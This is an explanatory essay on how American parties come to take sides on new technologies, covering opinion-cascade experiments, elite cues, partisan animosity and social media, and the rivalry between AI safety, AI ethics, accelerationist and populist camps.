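Cultural cognition may explain why people adopt their group's view of a technology, but not why the group holds that view rather than the opposite one. The group's view may sometimes be an accident. In an opinion cascade, each person follows those who gave their opinions earlier, so a few early opinions can decide what the group thinks. If parties take sides this way, Republicans and Democrats could easily have ended up with each other's positions on some technologies.

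Macy and colleagues tested whether chance decides which party takes which side by starting the same disputes several times. They took the method from Music Lab, an online experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people chose unfamiliar songs after seeing what others had downloaded. Some songs were hits in one group of listeners and among the least popular in another.

### The same disputes in ten worlds

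Macy and colleagues recruited 4,581 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, for two versions of their experiment. The simpler version was a survey of 2,271 people about "future controversies", with 20 statements on subjects such as robot lawyers, gas engines and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to avoid subjects on which people already had firm opinions or the parties already differed.

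The researchers assigned people at random to ten groups of about 227, which they called "worlds". In two worlds, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, the colour of each statement showed which party had been more likely to agree with it so far: blue for Democrats, red for Republicans, and purple if the parties were level. Each answer could change the colour that the next person saw. The participants did not know that the other worlds existed.

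In the two worlds without this information, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. Showing the information more than doubled the average partisan gap, from about 10 points to 29 among strong party supporters and from 8 to 21 among the rest.

The colours also made it much harder to predict which party would take which side. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats agreed more than Republicans in some worlds and less in others. In one world, most Democrats agreed with the statement about robot lawyers and most Republicans disagreed, while the parties took the opposite sides on gas engines. In another world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, but the reverse happened in four other worlds.

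In two worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely than others to think that life would be better in 100 years. In a third world, they were more likely to think so. Someone living in just one of these worlds could have thought the division was a matter of principle. In either of the first two, for example, they might have concluded that optimists like new kinds of money. Outside the laboratory, associating with similar people can also amplify chance correlations, according to *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*.

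The first ten people's answers predicted the outcome best. The gap between the parties among those ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The parties' leanings in the worlds without influence had a correlation of only 0.18 with the outcome. Squaring these correlations shows that the first ten answers accounted for about 45% of the variation and the uninfluenced leanings for about 3%. Elsewhere in the paper, Macy and colleagues give the second correlation as 0.43, which would raise the 3% to 18%, still well below 45%.

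### How ten answers can settle a dispute

Suppose five Democrats and five Republicans each decide by tossing a coin. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sets of answers. The parties tie if the same number of people agree in each. There is one way for nobody in either party to agree, 5 × 5 = 25 ways for exactly one person in each to agree, 10 × 10 = 100 ways for two in each, and so on. The total number of ties is

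1² + 5² + 10² + 10² + 5² + 1² = 252

The parties therefore tie about a quarter of the time (252/1,024 = 24.6%). Otherwise, one party already looks keener, even though nobody has an opinion. In the experiment, a division could form sooner, because the second person might already see a colour.

Such a lead would mean little if later participants ignored it. In the worlds with colours, however, 62% of answers matched the majority of earlier answers from the person's own party, compared with 51% in the worlds without them. As a simple illustration, suppose Democrats are ahead and people now answer in pairs, one from each party, with each person taking their party's apparent side 62% of the time. The Democratic lead grows by one if the Democrat agrees and the Republican doesn't, which has a probability of 0.62² = 0.384. It shrinks by one with a probability of 0.38² = 0.144. The standard formula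 for a gambler's luck running out then gives

chance that a lead of L ever disappears = (0.144 / 0.384)ᴸ ≈ 0.376ᴸ

A lead of one has a 38% chance of disappearing, a lead of three has a 5% chance, and a lead of ten has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the lead survives, the gap settles at about 62 − 38 = 24 points, close to the gap Macy and colleagues observed.

Chance matters most when the parties start close together, as they did on these deliberately obscure statements. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would agree with a statement without any influence, Republicans still look keener after the first ten answers 26% of the time. If the figures are 65% and 35%, this happens only 9% of the time.

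### What changed when people considered the reasons

The second version of the experiment, a game with 2,310 participants, gave more weight to such differences. Participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement in a separate survey. Before each prediction, they chose whether ideology, history or popularity was the most plausible explanation for their party's position. They gave their own opinion only after predicting.

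The researchers expected the prize to make people follow the crowd more, but it seems to have had the opposite effect. People who could see the earlier answers went against them in 38% of their predictions. Cascades still produced party divisions that varied between worlds, but the outcome now correlated more strongly with the uninfluenced leanings (0.69) than with the first ten answers (0.42). Macy and colleagues think that choosing an explanation drew people's attention to what might appeal to each party. This makes the survey version's result look less general, since real politicians and campaigners spend a lot of time thinking about what will appeal to their side.

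The effects of early accidents may also fade. When van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab data, he found that the groups who could see each other's choices were converging on the choices of people who couldn't. Macy and colleagues found no convergence, but they had designed their display partly to prevent it. It showed which party was ahead but not by how much, so one unusual answer rarely changed what the next person saw. They defend this as realistic because people usually know which party supports a policy without knowing how popular it is. They accept that their groups might have converged if the experiment had run longer.

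### When the early movers are politicians

In real disputes, the people who speak first are often politicians and commentators with large audiences. The best-known theory of how they influence the public comes from Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. It has three steps:

1. People receive political messages, and those who follow politics closely receive more of them.
2. They accept messages mainly from sources they trust, usually the leaders of their own party.
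3. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever accepted messages come to mind.

Attentive voters in both parties should move in the same direction when the parties' leaders agree, and should divide more than less attentive voters when the leaders disagree.

In a chapter called *The mainstream and polarization effects*, Zaller uses Richard Nixon's price controls as an example of political agreement. In late summer 1971, with inflation approaching 7%, Nixon announced on television that the government would control wages and prices. This was a major departure from his administration's policy, but commentators across the political spectrum welcomed it. Researchers at Columbia University happened to be surveying political activists at the time. Support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Support among Democratic activists, who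 already tended to favour controls, hardly changed. In Gallup polls, support among the whole public rose by about 10 points.

Nixon's activists presumably hadn't reconsidered the economics of price controls in a few days, so this is good evidence that an elite cue can reverse a party's position. But Nixon faced little opposition in Washington. Donald Trump had less success when he recommended Covid-19 vaccines in 2021, after Republicans had spent months hearing objections to them. His enthusiasm for AI may be a more effective cue. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties' supporters had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but have since moved apart.

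Cues might also explain why opinions on unrelated subjects go together. In a 2008 survey of registered voters, Zaller looked at the quarter who knew most about politics. Among those who wanted higher taxes on the rich, 84% favoured few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest of that quarter. A view on tax rates doesn't imply a view on abortion. But the survey can't show that people copied their leaders, because well-informed people might reach both views from the same underlying values.

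Even an opinion poll can act as a cue. In three experiments, researchers showed people charts of simulated poll results on policy proposals. People's views shifted towards those of the group in the chart, and charts that separated Democrats from Republicans could push the two sides further apart. The experiments are listed beside Macy and colleagues' paper in the US National Science Foundation's archive.

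### A party label against the content of a policy

Researchers can separate a party's influence from the merits of its policy by keeping the policy the same and changing who supports it. Cohen did this in *Party Over Policy* (2003) with students who held strong liberal or conservative views. Each student read a realistic but invented news report about one of two welfare plans. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and included full medical insurance, $2,000 in food stamps and college tuition. The harsh plan paid $250 a month, included partial medical insurance, and stopped for good after 18 months. Both were more extreme than almost any plan that American states offered at the time.

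Half the reports said that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the plan and only 10% of Republicans did. The other half reversed these figures. Students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| | Plan supported by Democrats | Plan supported by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal students | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservative students | 2.69 | 5.49 |

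These averages combine the two plans, because liberals did not favour the generous one significantly more than conservatives did once they knew which party supported it. Most students remembered the details of the plan accurately, so they had not skipped them. They said they were influenced most by those details and their own philosophy of government, and least by what the typical Democrat or Republican believes.

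The analysis covered only 72 students, whom Cohen had chosen for their strong views. The reports also quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan, so the students had more information than the label. Still, the differences between the columns are large, and the label could outweigh even an extreme contrast in benefits.

*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) used real cues from Trump, who had at different times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same kinds of policy. The people most likely to follow him in either direction included strong Republicans, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. The last finding seems to contradict Zaller's emphasis on attentive voters, but the experiment put cues in front of inattentive people, who miss many of them in everyday life.

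NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two large experiments in which American adults relied less on their party when they received factual details of a policy. Conditions that required more mental effort made no significant difference. The effect of the details varied between issues. Cohen's result is therefore better evidence that a party label can outweigh a policy's content than that it usually does.

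### Why some alignments are likelier than others

Macy and colleagues' design favoured cascades by reminding people of their party in the wording of each question and in the colours on the screen. The statements were also unfamiliar, and no company stood to lose money from the positions the parties took. If Democrats had come out in favour of robot lawyers in real life, lawyers, who give far more to Democrats than to Republicans, would probably have complained. But the experiment also left out things that could strengthen a cascade, such as arguments between participants, news coverage and advertising. The size of its effects is therefore a poor guide to how often real parties take sides by chance.

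Zaller now gives organised interests a much larger role. In his 1992 book, he imagined science-minded experts suggesting good policies to each party, which then passed them down to voters. He abandons that part of the theory in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012). There he argues that parties are coalitions of "policy demanders", interest groups and activists who each care intensely about a few issues and work together to nominate candidates committed to them. McCarty and Schickler (2018) explain that this school of thought treats successful politicians mainly as reliable agents of such groups. On this view, the first politicians to take a position on a new technology are not a random sample, because a politician who offends an important group in the coalition may lose the next nomination.

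Voters also limit what politicians can do. Zaller points out that leaders often follow opinions they expect the public to hold. John F. Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls at the time did not show such a strong commitment. When voters seem to follow a politician's cue, the politician may therefore sometimes have guessed correctly what they would want. Gabriel Lenz found that party supporters do adopt their leaders' views on major issues, but give those views little weight when they vote.

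Zaller admits that he has no strong evidence for his revised account as a whole. The history of climate policy gives it some support, since oil and coal donors already favoured Republicans before the parties' voters divided over global warming. Only an unlikely series of accidents would have made Republicans the party of carbon taxes. Chance may have affected the timing and bitterness of the conflict more than which side each party took. For example, Al Gore, the politician most closely associated with the subject, happened to be a Democrat.

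However, coalitions do not fix a party's position permanently. Macy and colleagues note that American parties have unexpectedly reversed long-standing positions on free trade, leadership of NATO and the legalisation of marijuana.

PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a similar argument about AI. The researchers expect voters to fit AI into existing disputes over unions, corporate regulation and free markets, so the parties' positions will not be entirely random. But a new technology can fit more than one dispute. Democrats might see robot lawyers as cheap legal help for poor tenants or as a threat to professional jobs. The first prominent politician to discuss them could influence which view comes to mind first.

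## What turns disagreement over policy into dislike of the other camp?

People can disagree about a policy and stay on good terms. In the scholarship experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe, though, most people gave party more weight than grades. *The dual nature of partisan prejudice* distinguishes between two explanations for this kind of bias. People may be attached to their party as a group, and they may object to the other side's views on moral and policy questions. If group attachment plays a part, people can dislike the other camp more than their disagreement over a technology would explain, even when their views are close.

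### Favouring a group that means nothing

According to an older theory, groups become hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif tested this at boys' holiday camps. He let the boys make friends, then put the friends on opposing sides, and the friendships quickly broke up. Many policy fights fit this theory. A carbon tax, for example, takes money from coal companies.

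In *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970), Henri Tajfel reported that groups discriminate even when they have nothing to fight over. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Teenagers aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers then privately told each teenager which group they were in, supposedly based on their answers but actually chosen at random. Finally, the teenagers divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only each person's code number and group.

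In experiments that divided people into groups at random, participants favoured their own group when allocating money. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that participants also tried to be fair, but cared more about beating the other group than about maximising their own group's money. In an invented example, they might choose to give 12 coins to a member of their own group and 6 to a member of the other, rather than 16 and 17. The bias appeared even when the researchers told participants that the groups were random. Tajfel and Turner's explanation is that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others.

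Critics replied that the participants were only doing what they thought the researchers expected. Tajfel and Turner answer that very few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those who did sometimes acted against it. *Manufacturing Pessimism* makes a broader objection that is harder to dismiss. The participants knew nothing about merit, need or past favours, which people normally consider when sharing things out, and the choices drew attention to the groups. The experiments therefore show that it takes very little to produce some bias, but they don't show how strong that bias is in ordinary life.

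They are also better evidence of favouritism than of hostility. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* reports favouritism in every country studied, though its strength varied widely. Generous participants discriminated more than selfish ones, which suggests some of the bias is kindness people reserve for their own side. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise a review of four decades of studies, which found that bias grew when researchers emphasised loyalty or competition, or led people to see the other group as immoral, and shrank when they emphasised equality.

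### When party overlaps with the rest of life

In the United States, party increasingly goes together with religion, region and lifestyle. The political scientist Lilliana Mason argues in *Uncivil Agreement* (2018) that this overlap makes people more hostile to the other party even when their policy opinions have not changed. A Democrat who goes to church with Republicans knows some she likes. If her congregation, neighbours and friends all vote as she does, she has fewer reasons to think well of the other party, and an election defeat can feel like a defeat for her whole way of life. Mason relies largely on surveys, so it is hard to rule out that hostile people also choose to live among others like themselves.

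People may separate by politics without meaning to. Tokita, Guess and Tarnita (2021), in *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks via information cascades*, built a computer model in which nobody knows how anyone else votes. In the model, a woman might join her friends in reacting angrily to a news story, then find that her usual newspaper treats the story as unimportant. She stops following one of the friends who misled her. If the two sides' newspapers differ on which stories matter, the friend she drops will more often be from the other side. As this happens many times, the whole network becomes sorted by politics.

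Tokita and colleagues then looked at real Twitter accounts. Users whose news environment was more polarised lost connections across political lines faster than expected by chance. The data show who unfollowed whom, but not why or whether they disliked each other.

### Mistaken beliefs about the other party

People who rarely meet their opponents have to guess what they are like, and they often guess wrong. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites a survey in which people guessed that 32% of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual and that 38% of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year. The true figures were 6% and 2.2%. These errors suggest that people picture each party as made up of the groups most closely associated with it.

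Democrats and Republicans also overestimate how prejudiced the other side is against them, how much it dehumanizes them, and how willing it is to use violence. These beliefs can sustain themselves, because a person who wrongly thinks her opponents hate her has a reason to hate them back. *Why partisans feel hated* adds that people are reluctant to compromise with opponents they see this way. Hostility falls when researchers correct some of these mistakes, so the mistakes probably cause part of it. But little research has examined where the mistakes come from, and people who already dislike the other party may be more willing to believe the worst about it.

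The dislike is often contempt for the other side's intelligence. In *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, Democrats and Republicans each rated the other as more unintelligent than immoral. Disputes about whether a technology is safe may be especially likely to provoke this reaction, since each side thinks the other misunderstands the evidence.

### Posts about the other side

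Social media can reward people for expressing hostility. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress, most of them from before the 2020 election. They counted emotional words and words that named the other side, such as "leftist" or the name of a Republican senator. They then estimated how each additional word of either kind was related to sharing, allowing for factors such as an account's number of followers.

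| Each additional word that... | Change in sharing |
|---|---|
| names the other side | +67% |
| expresses a negative emotion | +14% |
| expresses moral emotion | +10% |
| names one's own side | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| expresses a positive emotion | −5% |

Posts could name the other side without insulting it. One of the most shared posts from a liberal news outlet simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. But posts that named the other side drew many more "angry" and "haha" reactions on Facebook, so hostility or mockery probably explains much of their appeal. General labels such as "leftist" and "right-wing" were linked to an even larger increase in sharing, so the result wasn't due to Trump alone. The study is correlational and can't show that naming opponents caused the extra sharing, or that people who saw the posts came to dislike the other party more.

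Social media can explain only part of the rise in hostility. Rathje and colleagues cite research showing that polarisation has grown most among older Americans, who use social media least. They also cite an experiment in which people who temporarily gave up Facebook became less polarised on policy, so social media seems to have some influence.

### Paying people to follow the other side

If people are hostile partly because they live apart, showing them what the other side thinks might help. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested this on Twitter. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians,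 commentators, news organisations and campaign groups on the other side, but participants did not know this when they agreed.

Participants answered the same ten policy questions before and after, and the researchers used the answers to place each person on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on average, as if one in eight of them had moved a whole point. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance.

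Bail and colleagues also estimate a much larger shift, of 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every question about the messages. They assume that the change in the whole group happened among the people who complied, so the estimate is larger when fewer people count as compliant. The larger figure is therefore not separate evidence of a strong effect.

The experiment measured opinions on policy, so it is evidence about issue polarisation, not dislike. It also doesn't establish why Republicans reacted as they did, since seeing more political messages from either side might have had the same effect. The messages came from prominent political figures, whose views are further apart than those of ordinary voters, so a conversation with a neighbour might have had a different effect. Rathje and colleagues suggest that the opposing views people see on social media may be unusually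 harsh about the reader's side, because attacks spread so well.

### A model in which contact divides people

*How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* describes a mathematical model, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, that takes hostility as given and works out what it does to people's choices. Everyone belongs to a red or a blue party and faces a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to wear a mask. One at a time, people look at what their contacts have chosen. They want to match their own party and differ from the other one. Each person's score for "yes" is

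score = α × (own-party yes − own-party no) − β × (other-party yes − other-party no)

where each term in brackets counts contacts as a share of all the person's contacts. Attachment to one's own party is α, and animosity towards the other is β. A person chooses yes if the score is above a threshold and no if it is equally far below zero, and otherwise keeps their current choice. The threshold represents inertia, and the main results set it to zero.

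Suppose the parties are the same size, everybody can see everybody else, and 80% of each party wear masks. Each party contributes 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so everyone's score is 0.3 × (α − β). If attachment (α) is stronger than animosity (β), the score is positive and everyone ends up wearing a mask. If animosity is stronger, the score is negative, and people in both parties take off their masks until only half of each party wear one. This balance is unstable because if a few more Reds put masks on, other Reds copy them and Blues do the opposite, until the partisan gap reaches 100 points.

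When people see both parties equally, they cannot agree if their animosity toward the other party is stronger than their attachment to their own. Stronger attachment does not guarantee agreement, because members of a much smaller party may see so many opponents making a choice that they reject it.

The surprising result concerns contact. Let ρ be the share of a person's contacts who belong to their own party. For two parties of equal size, agreement then requires

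αρ > β(1 − ρ)

When attachment to one's own party (α) is 0.7 and animosity toward the other (β) is 0.5, people whose contacts are split evenly between the parties can agree, because 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 is more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only 40% of their contacts are from their own party, they can't, because 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 is less than 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. People with more animosity than attachment can still agree if they have little enough contact with the other party. If the two values are swapped, for example, they can agree when 60% of their contacts are from their own party, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 is more than 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

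News coverage can have the same effect as contact. If conservatives mostly see latte-drinking liberals in the news, they may give up lattes, which encourages liberals to drink more of them. So a news report that exaggerates a party division could help create one.

This result comes from a model in which "contact" means only seeing what the other side chooses. Because α and β never change, nobody in the model makes a friend in the other party or comes to dislike it less. The researchers got similar results when they ran the model on real networks of Facebook and Brightkite users, but they assigned the users to parties and simulated their choices. The test therefore shows that the mathematics works on realistic networks, but it doesn't show that people behave this way. People in the model also ignore the consequences of their choices, which is more plausible for drinks than for vaccines.

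Survey research cited in the paper finds that Americans' animosity toward the other party overtook their attachment to their own in 2012. But nobody has measured α and β directly, so we don't know whether the country has crossed the model's threshold. Bail's experiment only partly fits the model, because Republicans moved away from the other side's views but Democrats barely moved.

### Who gains from hostility?

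Candidates have an incentive to attack, because they may gain more by criticising opponents than by praising allies. In Rathje and colleagues' data, each word naming the other side went with 99% more sharing of posts by members of Congress, compared with 41% for news organisations. Dislike of the other party also now predicts how Americans vote better than warmth towards their own does.

Commentators compete for attention, and social media companies make money from it by selling advertising. According to a New York Times report that Rathje and colleagues cite, Facebook tested making posts less prominent if users had rated them "bad for the world". Engagement fell, and the company did not adopt the change.

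Fundraisers and advocacy groups probably face similar pressures, although the evidence is thinner. The environmental lobbyist who worked with conservative think tanks in the 1990s recalled that the cooperation hurt fundraising on both sides. But a widely shared attack may not win anyone over, since the people sharing it may already be loyal supporters. Americans also tell researchers they don't want leaders to express hostility towards the other party.

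*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a purely theoretical model to explore another reason leaders might benefit from a divided public. In the model, a ruling elite needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion, which AI makes cheaper by tailoring persuasive messages to each person. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones, and the elite doesn't know which policy it will want in future. Switching to the alternative policy means changing the minds of 40% of the public if 90% support the current one, but only 2% if 52% support it. If the cost rises with the square of the shift, the first switch costs 400 times as much as the second. An elite that intervenes at all therefore moves opinion towards an even split, and does so faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

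A rival changes the calculation. If two opposed elites take turns in power, an evenly split public is easy for the next one to win over. The current elite may prefer to build a majority so large that reversing it would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. As an illustration, suppose the policy is worth 1 and shifting a share x of the public costs kx². The majority is then safe once it reaches

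50% + √(1/k)

At k = 10 this is 82% of the public, and at k = 4 it is everyone. If persuasion is cheaper still, even unanimous support is not safe, and elites have no reason to build large majorities. In Kunievsky's simulations, opinion then drifts back toward an even split. At higher costs, competition can instead produce broad agreement, so cheaper persuasion does not always have the same effect.

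"Polarisation" in this model means only that the public is evenly split. The delivery drones and brain implants in the hypothetical country would both count as fully polarised, although only the implants divided the parties. Leaders in the model have a reason to keep the public divided, but they have no reason to make it angry because the voters have no feelings about one another.

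## How did people who work on AI risks split into rival camps?

People who worry about AI were criticising one another before political parties took much interest. The longest-running dispute is between AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased decisions and surveillance, and AI safety researchers, who fear that people could lose control of highly capable systems, with catastrophic results. The two groups are at odds even though both think AI companies are careless.

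### Separate origins

The safety camp grew out of enthusiasm for AI. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces it to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits. One teenage member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make it benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. His blog grew into LessWrong, an online forum about clear reasoning whose members took human-level AI seriously long before most people did.

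Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. It began with global poverty, but some of its leaders concluded that preventing human extinction mattered more, because extinction would also rule out all future lives. The movement's most influential funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has given more than $530 million to reduce risks from advanced AI. Justen works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds.

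People in the safety camp also helped build the industry they fear. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to their first major investor. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Seven senior OpenAI employees founded that company in 2021, reportedly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders on safety.

The ethics camp formed in the mid-2010s among researchers in universities and technology companies. Findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in tools for sentencing criminals helped it grow. One of its leading figures, Timnit Gebru, studied bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020 (Google called it a resignation). She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with grants from charities such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

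Safety researchers and ethics researchers learned to look for different causes of the same problem. If a hiring program keeps rejecting women, a safety researcher might suspect that its designers gave it the wrong goal. An ethics researcher would probably ask about the company's past hiring and who had a say in the design.

### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also the risk of people losing control of civilisation.

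The letter calling for an AI pause cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which Gebru wrote with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected within days. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms of AI were already happening and came from what people and companies did with it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for artificial media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

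AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* took a similar position, accepting that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real problems, but not in the way the letter implied. The letter's backers also invited suspicion. Elon Musk signed it, and his foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

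### What do the two camps disagree about?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, collected what each camp had written about the other. In the stereotype, ethics researchers care only about present social harms and dismiss progress in AI as hype, while safety researchers care only about extinction and treat it as a technical puzzle. Bristow and colleagues think this describes few people well, but they do find four real differences:

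- **Probability.** Safety researchers generally expect continued progress to produce systems that nobody can control. Ethics researchers consider this extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future.
- **Values.** Safety work mostly aims to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. Ethics work gives priority to people who already bear most of the harm.
- **Responsibility.** Ethics researchers think developers have a lot of control over how AI affects society. Safety researchers put more weight on competition between companies and countries, which limits what any one developer can do.
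- **Culture.** The camps come from different disciplines and argue differently. An earlier version of the paper, *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), describes safety researchers going to ethics conferences and asking people bluntly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. The ethics researchers felt interrogated.

The paper also finds that the camps support many of the same policies, and that people on both the political left and right take uncontrollable AI seriously. But it relies heavily on journalism, blogs and social media, where the angriest people may be overrepresented. It also withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every grievance.

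Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper "pure" if it matched keywords for only one of the two subjects, and labelled authors according to their papers. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp.

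That figure probably exaggerates the separation. An author counts as pure safety only if all her papers are classified as safety, so she can't have co-written a paper with a pure ethics author, because it would have changed at least one of their labels. Roytburg and Miller also found that 51% of authors with two or more papers had worked on both subjects.

Researchers have described the links between the camps as fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains joining the two. But when they randomly shuffled the labels that place authors in each camp, the share was still 53%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the dispute.

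Roytburg and Miller identify two serious arguments behind the split. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers reply that engineers can't easily turn demands for "justice" into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller consider the two kinds of work complementary, since tools for understanding a model's internal workings could also help auditors find bias. They conclude that the barriers between the camps are more social than intellectual. Counting co-authors can't show this, though, because disagreement about what matters may be the reason people avoid working together.

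### Accelerationists and populists

Both camps soon faced opponents who wanted AI to develop faster. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022 with an anonymous account that urged people to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and more advanced civilisations. Investors such as Marc Andreessen promoted a less mystical version, arguing that delaying AI leads to deaths it could have prevented and that regulation gives governments too much power.

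In June 2023, Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized, it’s worse than that* identified at least three extremes: people warning of doom, Marc Andreessen, and the ethics camp's Meredith Whittaker. Andreessen feared that regulation would create a cartel of approved companies, protected from competition with start-ups and with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

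Accelerationists and many ethics researchers both suspect that talk of extinction helps big AI companies. Ethics researchers think it makes the products sound powerful and distracts regulators from present harms. Accelerationists think it leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reports that David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder of using fear to get favourable regulation. Albergotti thinks Anthropic's leaders believe their warnings. Even if they do, the rules they want could protect the company from competitors.

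According to Justen, fewer people have called themselves e/acc since 2024, but much of the movement's outlook survives among the investors and officials of the "Tech Right", who gained influence under Trump.

They face opposition within their own party. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes populists such as Senator Josh Hawley, who worry about lost jobs, the power of a small elite, and the effects of AI on families. These populists propose limiting children's access to chatbots and restricting data centres, but are vaguer about how to protect workers. Their influence is uncertain. The campaign group Humans First says it represents Trump's base, but Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites a source who said nobody in the group has influence in the White House.

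Populists on the left also object to the power of technology companies, and some want to halt data centre construction. They sometimes cooperate with populists on the right. In 2025, Hawley and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon joined the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren in opposing a plan to discourage states from regulating AI.

### A map with six factions

In *The AI factions* (2026), Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, divides American AI politics into six groups. She updated the guide three days after the November 2026 elections, on which three of the groups had spent heavily.

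| Faction | Position or role |
|---|---|
| Tech Right | Expects AI to bring abundance and wants one federal law to replace state rules |
| AI Safety | Thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading laboratories |
| AI Ethics | Concentrates on bias and discrimination, and has influence but no election spending |
| AI Populists | Think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology |
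| MAGA Populists | Trump supporters who distrust big technology companies and have turned against data centres |
| Pragmatists | Work on the wording of bills |

The factions use the same words to mean different things. In a September version of the guide, Gage notes that "safety" can mean preventing extinction, discrimination or harm to children, while the Tech Right hears it as an excuse for rules that favour established companies. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) had already compared the term to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people define differently.

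The map comes from the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organisations use new technology. Higher Ground Labs announced the institute as a way to help Democratic groups. The map's progressive origin may be why it divides left-wing critics of AI into two factions by what they emphasise.

Other methods produce different groups. *AI discourse analyzed* used AI to summarise the posts of about 740 Twitter accounts and sorted the accounts into five clusters. People in two of the clusters were worried about safety, with one cluster hopeful about institutions and the other expecting disaster. None of the five was populist. Grouping people who post about AI will give different results from grouping those who fund or fight elections.

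### Does the safety camp provoke its own opponents?

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argues that the safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises large sums, places sympathisers in governments and companies, recruits students and tries to keep some research secret. Ngo thinks it is more power-seeking than most advocacy groups because its members care intensely about results, feel that time is short and focus on elites.

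Outsiders cannot easily check whether someone wants power for good reasons, so they resist anyone who seems to be gathering it. Ngo's examples include criticism of billionaire donors, ethics researchers asking whose values AI will follow, and the accelerationist movement. He expects fiercer struggles as more people realise how much power AI confers. He advises safety campaigners to inform the public, help prevent any group from gaining too much power, and support competent officials, even those not yet worried about AI. He also warns against feeling personally responsible for making everything go well, because people who feel this way try to control others, meet resistance and then seek more control.

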